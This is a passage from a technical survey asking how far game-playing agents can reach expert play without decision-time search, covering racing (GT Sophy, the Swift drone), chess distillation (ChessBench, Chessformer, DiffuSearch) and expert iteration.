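GT Sophy's team set the discount factor γ to 0.9896, with ten steps per second. OpenAI's formula for the reward horizon, the step length divided by 1 − γ, gives GT Sophy a horizon of about 9.6 seconds, compared with OpenAI Five's final horizon of 14 minutes. The short horizon may partly explain GT Sophy's weak race strategy, such as passing too early on a long straight, because some of the harm from a bad decision comes late enough to be heavily discounted.

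The agent learned to drive fast through rewards for progress along the track and penalties for leaving it, hitting walls or sliding. To race others, it also needed a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars, because otherwise it could learn to follow a fast opponent without risking a pass.

Racing etiquette was harder to turn into a reward because human stewards decide who caused a collision, and their judgements depend on context. When the team tried to assign blame automatically, stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive. The final reward penalised GT Sophy for every collision, regardless of fault, and added penalties for hits from behind and, on the fastest track, for unsporting contact. Agents that trained only against the game's slower built-in drivers also became too aggressive, while those that trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive.

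Racing against copies of itself was not enough to prepare GT Sophy for humans, because the copies drive too much alike and a human may brake slightly earlier than expected. The team therefore added other opponents, and a retired competitive driver helped choose critical situations for the agent to practise, such as passing from another car's slipstream. Within a day or two, GT Sophy learned to lap faster than 95% of the players in a reference set. It then trained for another nine days or more to take the last tenths of a second off its lap times.

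In July 2021 three top drivers tried to beat its lap times alone on the track:

| Track | Driver | Driver's best (s) | GT Sophy (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 | 106.417 |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 | 114.249 |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 | 193.080 |

The drivers could watch a "ghost" of GT Sophy's car as they drove, and some learned from it. Gallo later improved to 114.181 seconds, faster than GT Sophy's time in the contest.

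GT Sophy did less well at first when racing in traffic. In July, four copies of it lost a team event to four of the world's best players, 86 points to 70. Its developers then enlarged the network, improved the training and changed the mix of opponents, and GT Sophy won the October rematch 104 to 52. On Sarthe, one of its cars collided with a human driver in the first corners, fell to last place and still won the race. Neither version used search, so the improvement came from the larger network and the changes to training.

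The rematch also involved a good deal of human selection. A committee chose the policies from many saved versions, after tests against other agents and professional test drivers. On Sarthe, GT Sophy used one policy for the crowded start and switched to a more competitive one after 2,100 metres. The result covers three combinations of car and track, and the team chose rewards and practice situations for each. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published, one referee called the performance impressive but doubted that the result was general or novel enough for the journal.

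### How much of the winning was speed

Some of this success may come from fast, precise execution rather than good decisions. If so, the wins are weaker evidence about whether an agent can do without planning, because the agents may have won through skills that depend little on planning.

The evidence is mixed on how much AlphaStar's wins depended on mechanical advantages over humans. It swept its matches against two professionals before stricter limits applied to its actions and camera. But raising the action limit in training made the agent weaker, possibly because it learned more about controlling units and less about varied strategies. Limiting its speed also doesn't remove every advantage, since AlphaStar never misclicks or tires, however few actions it takes.

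OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the typical human visual reaction time of about 250 milliseconds. It also saw all the available information at every step, while humans have to click around the map and through menus to find it. Its five copies received nearly identical information and had learned the same policy, which must have made teamwork easier. OpenAI didn't test how much these advantages helped.

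GT Sophy is the only one of the three whose developers directly tested the effect of slower reactions. It normally responded in 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with an estimated 200 to 250 for professional athletes. Wurman and colleagues retrained it with added delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and all three versions still set superhuman lap times on the Maggiore track. Reaction speed therefore can't be the main reason for its fast laps. However, the test did not include other cars, and quick reactions probably matter more when an opponent does something unexpected. GT Sophy also had exact knowledge of the track and of cars behind it, although human drivers had finer control of the steering and pedals.

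### Later agents in Gran Turismo

Researchers have since moved GT Sophy to a newer game, Gran Turismo 7, without adding a planner. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses a production-level GT Sophy as its baseline and still trains its agents with QR-SAC, but it replaces the hand-tuned reward formula with code written by a language model.

Other work has reduced GT Sophy's information advantage by training agents that see the game through images. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) judged its agent's solo driving by whether it beat the fastest of more than 130,000 human laps in each scenario. It used GT Sophy, retrained for the new game with its original method, as the upper bound for comparison.

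*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) extended this to races against other cars. Its agent performed about as well as GT Sophy and better than Mikail Hizal, a champion at Gran Turismo World Series events in 2019 and 2020. On Sarthe, it beat most of Hizal's results but spent more time in contact with other cars. GT Sophy had fewer collisions there, which the paper attributes to its precise information about opponents. Like GT Sophy, these agents are policies trained by reinforcement learning. The game's built-in driver is closer to a planner, since it follows a human expert's line using rules similar to model predictive control, but it is much weaker.

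### Champion-level drone racing

Drone racing applies the same approach outside simulation. Pilots fly small quadcopters through a series of gates at over 100 km/h while watching video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that raced three human champions on a track with seven gates. Swift estimates its position and speed from its camera and motion sensors. A small policy network, with two layers of 128 units, turns 31 numbers into commands for thrust and rotation. Training also used a value network, but of the two networks, only the policy ran on the drone, and the drone did not compare possible future paths.

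Swift's policy learned in simulation in 50 minutes. The team then adjusted the simulator using about 50 seconds of real flight and trained the policy further. Swift won 15 of 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also recorded the fastest race, by half a second.

Swift's quick reactions explain only part of its half-second lead. Its delay between sensing and acting was 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it left the start about 120 milliseconds earlier, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the lead. It also flew tighter turns. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it optimised its path over a longer stretch than human pilots, who plan about one gate ahead. If they are right, a policy without a planner can act with more foresight than people who plan, because it was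 trained to account for later gates.

Swift could not perceive its opponent, so it could not anticipate the opponent's moves. It flew as fast as it could whether it was ahead or behind, while humans could slow down to protect a lead. Of its ten losses, four came from collisions with the other drone, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower.

A later drone needed fewer sensors and no outside tracking system during preparation. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes this drone, which won a tournament against humans in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Its network has only three layers of 64 units and sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. The system uses a model of the drone's motion to work out where the drone is now, not to choose among possible futures.

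The drone beat three world champions in knockout heats, and its fastest run took about 16.6 seconds. The published results list no finishing times for the three humans in those heats, so the wins are little evidence of how close the races would have been if both sides had finished. The results list no time for either side in the final. But the fastest human time listed in the other heats was 19.14 seconds, which suggests that the drone was faster.

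Some strong racing drones do plan. The drone in *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) used model predictive control, a form of decision-time planning, to follow a precomputed fastest path. Its best lap took 5.60 seconds, compared with 5.04 for the human pilot, who won head to head. In January 2026 a drone from the same institute in Abu Dhabi lost a final to the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim by five heats to four. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, attributes the loss to crashes from which the drone could not recover, but doesn't say what controller it used, so the match isn't evidence for or against flying without a planner.

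Comparing teams at the same event is unreliable. At the April 2025 competition, the *MonoRace* drone reached speeds of up to 100 km/h. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a drone at the same event that used a planner and reached 43.2 km/h in the main time trial. The teams also differed in how well their drones could estimate their position, and a drone with an uncertain position estimate has to fly slowly however it chooses its commands.

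Kaufmann and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in simulation, between Swift and a planner that followed a precomputed fastest path with model predictive control. The planner was fastest when it had perfect information and flew a simple drone that behaved as its model predicted. When the simulation included realistic aerodynamics or realistic sensor errors, the planner could not complete a single lap, while Swift, which had trained on data about those errors, slowed down only a little. Giving the planner the same data about sensor errors helped, but only Swift completed the track reliably. The planner was therefore reliable only when its model was accurate. Because the planner and Swift were separate controllers, the experiment did not test what planning would have added to Swift's own policy.

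## Distillation experiments in chess

Chess has none of the obstacles that made search impractical in StarCraft and Dota, so it is a good place to test how much of a search-based engine's ability a network can learn without searching. Researchers test this by distillation, training a network to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or slower system. Ruoss and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind and published their data as ChessBench, a collection of chess positions and moves with Stockfish's evaluations.

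### How ChessBench turns search into labels

The team built the dataset in four steps:

1. **Collecting positions.** They downloaded 10 million games that people had played on Lichess in February 2023, extracted every position and removed duplicates. This left about 530 million positions.
2. **Searching.** Stockfish 16 searched each position for 50 milliseconds. It also spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations of moves. A single copy of Stockfish would need about 24 years for this.
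3. **Converting scores.** Stockfish gives its score c in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The team converted it to a chance of winning with the formula win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208·c)). An advantage of one pawn becomes 59%, and an advantage of three pawns becomes 75%. Every forced checkmate becomes 100%, however many moves it takes.
4. **Sorting into bins.** They divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, each about 0.8 percentage points wide. The network's task is to predict the right bin.

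The network is a transformer that reads a position as 77 characters: 64 for the squares and the rest for details such as whose turn it is and who may still castle. When it evaluates a move, it also reads a code for that move. It then outputs a probability P(z | s, a) for each bin z, given position s and move a. Training minimizes

loss = −Σ q(z) · log P(z | s, a)

Here q is the label, which puts most of its weight on the correct bin and some on the neighbouring bins, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of three quarters of a bin. A prediction one bin off therefore incurs a smaller loss than one that is far off.

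The three policies use networks with different training targets. The argmax Q policy uses a network that predicts *action values*, the win percentage after a given move. The argmin V policy uses one that predicts *state values*, the win percentage of a position. The argmax P policy uses a network trained by *behavioural cloning* to predict Stockfish's best move.

To get a single value for a move from the 128 probabilities, the action-value policy takes their average:

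Q(s, a) = Σ z · P(z | s, a)

where z now stands for the win percentage of each bin. A move that the network considers equally likely to be worth 90% or 10% scores 50%, so it loses to a move that is certainly worth 55%. The strongest ChessBench agents use action values, so their ratings belong to the borderline case of looking one move ahead.

Memorization can't explain how well these networks play. About 15% of the positions in the test games also appear in the training data, but mostly from the first few moves. Only 1.3% of the starting positions in the test puzzles appear in the training data.

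### How close the networks came to Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues trained networks of three sizes on the full dataset and had them play a tournament against each other and several engines, with 400 games per pair. They also tested the networks on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the network found every move of the solution.

| Agent | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
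| 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The last row shows the version of Stockfish that supplied the labels. The largest network is rated 412 points below it, so it should score eight or nine points in 100 games against it. This version of Stockfish played below its full strength because it had to spend as much time on bad moves as on good ones. When Stockfish could divide 1.5 seconds per position freely among moves, roughly the same total time, it reached a rating of 2935.

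It isn't clear that increasing network size would close the gap. The two larger networks have the same width, but the 270-million-parameter one has 16 layers instead of eight, and this doubling added 40 points. If each further doubling added another 40, matching the teacher would take about ten more doublings, or a network about a thousand times larger. This is a crude extrapolation from one step, but it suggests that replacing Stockfish's 50-millisecond search through scale alone would take a lot of compute.

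A later test casts doubt on whether the 270-million-parameter network is stronger than the 136-million one. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, had each of the three networks play 1,000 games against Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000. The 9-million network reached 2403, the 270-million one 2505 and the 136-million one 2584, with scores of about 91%, 95% and 97%. This reversed the earlier order of the larger two. At scores this high, two extra points in 100 games raise the rating by about 80, so small differences in how a network plays against one weak opponent can change its rating a lot. In matches against three of Badanin's own networks, the 270-million network did slightly better than the 136-million one against two of them and worse against the third. Both larger networks rated above the smallest in this test and the earlier one.

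### What the ablations show

The ChessBench team varied its choices one at a time to find out which mattered. These experiments used at most a million games and small networks, most with about 9 million parameters.

The action-value policy's lead over the state-value policy seems to come mostly from having more training labels. With the same million games, the action-value policy was 235 Elo points stronger than the state-value policy and 492 points stronger than behavioural cloning. But each position has about 30 legal moves, so the action-value network had about 30 times as many labels. When all three networks had 40 million labels, the action-value and state-value policies were almost equal, at 252 and 264 points above behavioural cloning.

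Behavioural cloning remained weaker than the two value policies even with equal data. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that this is because its label gives only the best move and omits Stockfish's evaluations of the others. They expect that training on Stockfish's preferences over all moves would largely close the gap. The cloning policy also lacks the value policies' one-ply lookahead, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this from that of the less informative label.

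More data and larger networks generally helped, especially together. With only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, fitting their training positions while getting worse on new ones. With 100,000 games or more, they did not overfit.

The depth experiment bears most directly on search. A transformer processes a position layer by layer, so a deeper one has room for a longer chain of calculation, including, in principle, a calculation about future moves. The team changed the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed:

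| Layers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

Gains stopped at about 16 layers, possibly because longer calculations did not help the networks. But with a fixed number of parameters, a deeper network has to be narrower, so the 32-layer network's lost width may have offset the benefit of its extra depth. The four-layer network also did much worse than the two-layer one, which has no obvious explanation in terms of chess and suggests that some of these networks trained badly. The table is good evidence that very shallow networks play poorly, but weak evidence about how much depth a strong network can use.

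Giving Stockfish more time to produce the labels made little difference. The small network solved 84.0% of puzzles when Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move and 83.3% when it spent half a second. The choice of positions mattered much more. Networks trained on common positions as often as they occur in real games solved 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for networks trained on each distinct position equally often. The team thinks the greater variety helped.

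Most of these comparisons use puzzles, which are an imperfect guide to playing strength. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, trained a stronger chess network further on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against its original version. Unlike most positions in a game, puzzles always contain a winning combination. The ChessBench networks did not train on puzzles, and their puzzle scores mostly rose along with their ratings, so this problem probably affects them less. Still, a difference of one or two percentage points in puzzle accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a stronger player.

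### The "grandmaster" label

Ruoss and colleagues describe their largest network as playing at grandmaster level. They base this on its rating of 2895 in 174 fast games against humans on Lichess. The same network was rated 2299 in another 228 games, nearly all against other programs.

The agent also had some help. It sees only the current position, which creates two problems that its developers had to work around:

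- **Repetition.** A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. The network can't tell whether a position has occurred before. The team therefore added a check for moves that would bring about the third repetition and set their value to 50%. The agent still could not see a repetition coming several moves ahead.
- **Dithering in won positions.** Every forced checkmate has the label 100%, and the top bin also holds any position in which a player is ahead by the equivalent of about 13 pawns. In such positions, many moves look equally good. In one game against a human, the small network could force checkmate in three moves but played a move that led to checkmate in five. As it has no memory of its plan, it can switch between winning plans without completing any, and eventually draw or even lose.

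To stop the agent from dithering, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose some of its moves. If the network valued its top five moves at more than 99% and Stockfish's evaluations agreed, the agent played the one Stockfish rated highest. For those moves, the agent was using explicit search. This could not rescue a bad position, but it could turn some draws into wins. Ruoss and colleagues give no rating for the agent without Stockfish's help, so the effect on its 2895 rating is unknown.

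The LessWrong post *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* argues against the label. A player needs a FIDE rating of 2500 to become a grandmaster. If Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points higher, as the post guesses, the network's Lichess rating of 2895 corresponds to about 2600 to 2700, well above that threshold. But the difference may grow at the top. Magnus Carlsen's peak on Lichess is 500 points above his FIDE peak, and subtracting 500 would put the network just below 2400. The post also points out that Lichess doesn't automatically pair bots with humans. People have to find the bot and challenge it, and those who do may differ from other players with the same rating. Finally, the team asked strong players to comment on the network's games but reported no matches between them and the network.

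Members of the team replied in the comments that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz, or fast chess, and had lost only two of 365 games against humans. They added that some of its supposedly weak opponents were strong players using second accounts. The critic accepted this and updated the post. The 6–0 result is good evidence that the network can beat a grandmaster at blitz. The overall record is harder to interpret, since the opponents ranged from beginners to grandmasters and their ratings are not public.

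Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the gap of almost 600 points between the ratings against humans and bots:

- Humans often resign lost positions, while bots play on and sometimes escape because the network dithers.
- Humans and bots on Lichess rarely play each other, so the two groups' ratings may not be on the same scale.
- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots punish more reliably than humans do.

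Only the last explanation is directly about the lack of search, and some evidence supports it. Chess masters who studied the games found that most losses to bots came from a single tactical blunder. In one, the network captured a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn move. Against a human, it gave up a piece for an attack that was unsound according to Stockfish, but the opponent missed the right defence, made a serious mistake six moves later and lost. A tactical error that could lose to a bot can therefore still win against a person. Nobody has measured how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

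*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also uses "grandmaster-level" for the policy of BT4, a transformer from the Leela project. Its only evidence from games with people is a 5–0 score against one player rated above 2100. A grandmaster could produce that score, but so could a much weaker player. If there were no draws, a player rated 2300 would win all five games against someone rated 2100 about a quarter of the time.

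Miłosz and colleagues write "master" instead of "grandmaster". They note that ratings depend heavily on the pool of opponents, that all the other evidence against humans comes from blitz games on Lichess, and that nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, where each player has hours. The lack of search should hurt most in slow games. The published evidence supports the claim that the networks play at grandmaster strength in online blitz against humans, but their strength in the slow games that decide grandmaster titles is unknown.

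### Chessformer

Some searchless chess players are now stronger than the ChessBench networks. In February 2024, the Lc0 team reported that its newest networks solved more hard puzzles than ChessBench's 270-million-parameter network. Later that year, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) described an Lc0-family network that reached a rating of 2347 with a single evaluation per move, using about 30 times less computation per move than the ChessBench network.

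The improvement came partly from how the network represents the board. A transformer works on a set of *tokens*, or pieces of input, and uses *attention* to set how much each token draws on every other one. Attention alone does not account for where tokens are, so designers add information about position. Many common methods of doing this weaken attention as the distance between tokens grows. That works for text, where nearby words tend to matter most, but it suits chess less well, because a bishop in one corner can capture a piece in the opposite corner while having no effect on the square beside it.

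Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, built the current version around this problem. Each of the 64 squares is a token, which holds the piece on that square now and in the previous seven positions. The attention score between squares i and j has two parts:

score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d + B(i, j)

The first term is ordinary attention. The network computes a query vector q_i for one square and a key vector k_j for the other, both of length d, and the score is high when they match. The second term, B, is the *geometric attention bias*, and the network computes it in three steps:

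1. It compresses the whole board into a short summary.
2. From the summary, it computes a set of weights for each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer.
3. It uses these weights to mix a set of learned templates. Each template is a 64-by-64 table with one entry for every pair of squares.

The bias can therefore change with the position. In one attention head, it covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and concentrates on king moves near the end. In an example from the paper, ordinary attention from a rook's square highlights the important pieces, the bias highlights the squares a rook could reach, and the two together highlight an enemy knight that can't safely move.

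The network computes a query for every square a piece might leave and a key for every square it might reach, then scores each move by how well its query and key match. The resulting 4,096 scores cover every legal move except pawn promotions, for which the network adds a small correction.

Monroe and colleagues trained a 191-million-parameter version on games that Leela had played against itself with search, so this network too learned from a searching teacher. They then repeated the ChessBench evaluation, with the 270-million-parameter network fixed at its published rating:

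| Agent | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, policy | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, value after each legal move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| ChessBench, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| Older Leela convolutional network, policy | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |

Choosing each move from a single evaluation, Chessformer should score about 61 points in 100 games against the ChessBench network, using about 1/56 of the computation. Most of the saving comes from running the network once per turn instead of once for each legal move, which Monroe and colleagues count as 20 evaluations. Each Chessformer evaluation also takes just over a third of the computation of a ChessBench evaluation. With the same one-move lookahead as the ChessBench network, Chessformer should score about 72 points in 100 games.

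The geometric bias explains only part of this lead. In a controlled test with networks of about 4 million parameters, it gave 83 more Elo points than a method that assigns each square a fixed learned code. The large Chessformer also differs from the ChessBench network in its training games, labels and input. It receives earlier positions and flags for repeated ones, so it can recognise a repetition, which the ChessBench network cannot.

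These ratings also can't settle the argument about grandmasters, because they come from games between programs, on a scale anchored to the ChessBench network's rating of 2299 against bots. Adding Chessformer's 75-point lead to that network's 2895 rating against humans would assume that the networks' weaknesses matter equally against humans and programs, which the ChessBench results give reason to doubt.

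Miłosz and colleagues asked whether imitation itself was holding this network back. A search spreads its visits over several moves, and copying those visits is not quite the same as learning which move wins for a player who won't search afterwards. A searchless player also reaches different positions from those in its teacher's games. The team therefore trained the released Leela network further by self-play, without any search. After a move from position s to s′, they computed

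A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

where v is the network's estimate of the expected score for the player to move. If the estimate was 0.50 before the move and is 0.45 for the opponent afterwards, A is 0.05 and training makes the move more likely. A penalty keeps the network from abandoning other moves that the original version thought promising.

After 2,000 training steps, the highest-rated version had gained about 17 rating points. Against the original, it won 361 games, drew 318 and lost 321. Miłosz and colleagues note that part of this gain is probably luck, because they picked the best of many versions. The small gain suggests that imitating search had left little strength that was easy to recover, though longer training might recover more.

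### DiffuSearch

The networks so far predict only a move or a value. DiffuSearch, which Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, developed, also predicts what will happen next. Given a position s₀, it learns to produce the sequence

a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, s₃, a₃

where a₀ is the move to play, s₁ the position after it, a₁ the opponent's reply, and so on for four moves in all. The training sequences contain Stockfish's best move for each side.

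The network produces this sequence by *diffusion*, a method best known from image generators. During training, the program hides a random part of the sequence and the network learns to fill it in. To choose a move in a game, it works as follows:

1. It starts with the current position and a completely hidden future.
2. It predicts the whole sequence at once.
3. It keeps the parts it is most confident about and hides the rest again.
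4. It repeats this for 20 rounds, hiding less each time, and then plays the first move.

In DiffuSearch, every part of the sequence can influence every other part, so a predicted reply can change the choice of the first move. This resembles search because the agent produces future positions before it acts. But it works on a single line of play, and no programmed procedure generates alternatives and compares their values. DiffuSearch is therefore searchless by the definition used for the other agents, though it uses much more computation per move than a single evaluation, and its training explicitly teaches it to look ahead.

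Ye and colleagues compared it with networks of the same design, about 7 million parameters each, that they trained on the same games:

| Agent | Elo, 10,000 games | Elo, 100,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the best move | 1075 | 1467 |
| Action values | 1294 | 1521 |
| Policy and value networks with 100 MCTS simulations | 1186 | 1469 |
| DiffuSearch | 1728 | 1995 |

DiffuSearch beat the agent with explicit search by more than 500 points in both cases, but the search was weak because it relied on a value network trained on little data. That network rated below 1100 when used alone to choose moves. With 100,000 games, adding MCTS gained only two points over plain imitation. The result shows that learned prediction can beat search with a poor value function, but not how it would compare with search that uses a good one.

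With 10,000 training games, the first predicted move was almost always legal, but only about half of the predicted fourth moves were. The predictions improved with more data, and with 100,000 games, more than 90% of the predicted positions were valid and matched the move before them.

It is also uncertain whether DiffuSearch plays better because it foresees good lines of play. When trained without any future to predict, the network matched Stockfish's move in 22.1% of test positions. Training it to predict random moves and unrelated positions raised this only to 22.7%. When the later moves were random but each position followed correctly from the move before, accuracy rose to 39.5%. Using Stockfish's best moves instead raised it to 41.3%. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning how moves change the board, including the position right after the agent's own move, and little came from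 predicting strong replies.

A network with much more data might learn how moves change the board without the extra task of predicting the future. When the training set grew from 10,000 to 100,000 games, DiffuSearch's lead over plain imitation shrank from 653 points to 528, although its lead over the action-value network grew slightly, from 434 to 474. Even the larger set was a hundredth the size of ChessBench, so these experiments can't show whether predicting the future would improve the strongest searchless networks.

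## Tracing the training data: how much search went into searchless agents

Ruoss and colleagues count 8,864 days, or about 24 years, of Stockfish time spent producing the ChessBench labels. At 1.5 seconds per position and 40 moves per game, that would be enough to search for one side of almost 13 million games. Moving the search from the game to the training data saves computation only if the network plays a great many games.

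Stockfish 16, which produced the labels, scores positions with a small neural network. That network itself learned from the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish that relied on human chess heuristics.

An agent that learned from search shows that a network can absorb the results of search, but showing that the same skill is possible with no search at any stage requires an agent that learned without it.

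### Expert iteration and the AlphaZero loop

Stockfish was a fixed teacher for ChessBench. In *expert iteration*, the teacher gets better as the student does. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed the method for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. DeepMind independently used the same idea in AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. The loop has four steps:

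1. **Play.** The current network, called the *apprentice*, plays against itself to produce positions. In AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the network plays these games with the help of search.
2. **Search.** A tree search, called the *expert*, examines each position. The network suggests which moves to try first and, in most versions, scores the positions that the search reaches.
3. **Imitate.** The network trains to predict the expert's choices.
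4. **Repeat.** The improved network guides the next round of search, so the expert improves too.

*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classifies expert iteration as a form of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Expert iteration improves the policy by looking many steps ahead, while the standard version looks only one step ahead.

The policy's training target is the share of the search's visits that each move received. If N(a) is the number of visits to move a, the target is π(a) = N(a) / Σ N(b), and the policy loss is

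L_policy = −Σ π(a) · log p(a)

where p(a) is the probability that the network gives to the move. AlphaZero adds a value loss and a small penalty on large weights:

L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c·‖θ‖²

Here z is the final result, v is the network's prediction of it, θ stands for the weights, and c sets the size of the penalty. Anthony and colleagues used a different value loss, −z·log v − (1 − z)·log(1 − v), with z equal to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. They took z from games the apprentice finished by itself, because it was impractical to have the expert play enough games.

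Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 0.6, move B 0.3 and all other moves together 0.1. After 300 simulations, the search has visited A 100 times, B 180 times and the others 20 times. The training targets are each move's share of the visits: 0.33, 0.60 and 0.07. Treating the other moves as one, the policy loss starts at 1.05 and falls to 0.85 if the network matches the targets exactly. The network then prefers B in a single pass, although a search was needed to find that B was better.

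The share of search visits each move received was a better training target than the search's final choice. In Hex, networks trained on each kind of target predicted the expert's move about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo stronger. Training on visit shares penalizes a network less for confusing two nearly equal moves than for picking a clearly bad one, so it gives more weight to decisions where a mistake does more harm.

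With more training data, the Hex network, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games against the plain MCTS it was trained on, which ran 10,000 simulations per move. When the network guided the same kind of search, the combination won 97% of its games against the plain version. Doubling the plain version's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. Later in training, apprentice networks playing without search comfortably beat experts from earlier in the run.

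*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measures how much extra training can replace search during play. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards of up to 9×9, using a search of 64 nodes per move, and then varied the size of the search during play. At equal playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed during play by a factor of about 15, down to a search of a single node. By that rule, an agent that needs 225 nodes per move could play equally well with one node if it were trained with 100 times as much compute.

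This rate surprised Jones, who had expected computation during play to be much more effective than computation in training, since play has to solve only one position while training has to prepare for all of them. The rate also favours training more than the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues does, probably because what a network learns in one position carries over to many others. But the rate compares multiples, and making a large training run ten times larger takes far more computation than making one game's search 15 times larger. The training runs also included search, so they provide little evidence of how an agent would fare without any.

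### What taught each agent

Leela's networks come from the same kind of loop. Monroe and colleagues trained Chessformer on self-play games from an April 2024 run of Leela, using only games played after its strength had levelled off. A 100-million-parameter transformer played these games, searching 600 nodes per move. In early tests, models trained on games from a convolutional network reached almost the same strength, which suggests that the teacher's strength with search matters more than its type of network.

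At the other extreme is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s. It learned by playing against itself, without tree search. After each move, it adjusted its estimate of the previous position towards its estimate of the new one. In its simplest form, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α·(V(s′) − V(s))

where α sets the size of the adjustment. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of V(s′), so information about winning and losing gradually spreads back to earlier positions. To choose a move, TD-Gammon scored the position after each legal way of playing its dice roll, which makes it a borderline case of one-ply lookahead. Later versions added hand-designed features and a shallow search during play, so their results against leading players overstate what the network could do alone. The dice probably helped too, because they forced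 the program into varied positions that self-play in chess or Go might never reach.

| Agent | What it learned from | Search in training |
|---|---|---|
| ChessBench networks | Stockfish's scores for moves in positions from human games | About 8,864 days of engine time |
| Leela and Chessformer | MCTS visit counts and game results | 600 nodes per move for Chessformer's data |
| AlphaStar | Human replays, then league self-play | None by a program |
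| OpenAI Five | Self-play with hand-designed rewards | None |
| GT Sophy | Practice against built-in drivers and other agents | None |
| TD-Gammon | Self-play | None beyond one ply |

OpenAI Five and GT Sophy learned from the rewards that followed their own actions, and no program compared several continuations of the same situation to tell them which was best. Self-play could be called a kind of search too, since the agent tries actions and learns from what follows, and both agents experienced an enormous number of possible futures. But because their training included no such comparisons, they are better evidence than any of the chess networks that expert play can develop without tree search, although their games reward fast and precise execution more than chess does.

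### Look-ahead in human games

AlphaStar is harder to classify because it first learned from replays of human games, and human players plan. A StarCraft player may build a defence because they expect an attack a minute later, and a network that copies the decision benefits from that foresight without doing the reasoning. Players also did much of their planning before the game, when they worked out and shared openings. AlphaStar's later training kept it close to the human replays, so some of its apparent foresight probably comes from human planning, although nobody has measured how much.

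Some indirect evidence comes from chess, where Monroe and colleagues also trained a network, Maia-3, to predict the moves of human players of different strengths. Without search, it correctly predicted 57.1% of moves in fast games on Lichess. The previous best system, which had more than four times as many parameters, predicted 55.9% with search and 55.7% without. Maia-3's advantage was largest for very strong players, who presumably calculate the most.

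These results are weak evidence that a network can learn the conclusions of human calculation, because fast games leave little time to calculate and many moves may come from intuition. A network could also predict most ordinary moves correctly while missing the few that depended on a long calculation.

Human look-ahead also provides a limited training signal, because a replay records the move a player chose but not the alternatives they considered or why they rejected them. In ChessBench, by contrast, Stockfish scores every legal move. Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that predicts moves from the written record of a game. It reached a rating of 1755 against bots on Lichess and solved 66.5% of puzzles, far below their own networks. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human data, since the model was not built for chess and its training text could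 have included games between engines.

### Fine-tuning Chessformer without search

Miłosz and colleagues trained Leela's released Chessformer further by self-play to correct two mismatches between imitating a search and playing without one. The targets differ, because visit counts only roughly indicate the best move for a searchless player, and so do the positions that arise.

In expert iteration as practised in Hex, the apprentice plays the games and the expert only labels positions from them. This reduces the mismatch in positions but not the mismatch in targets.

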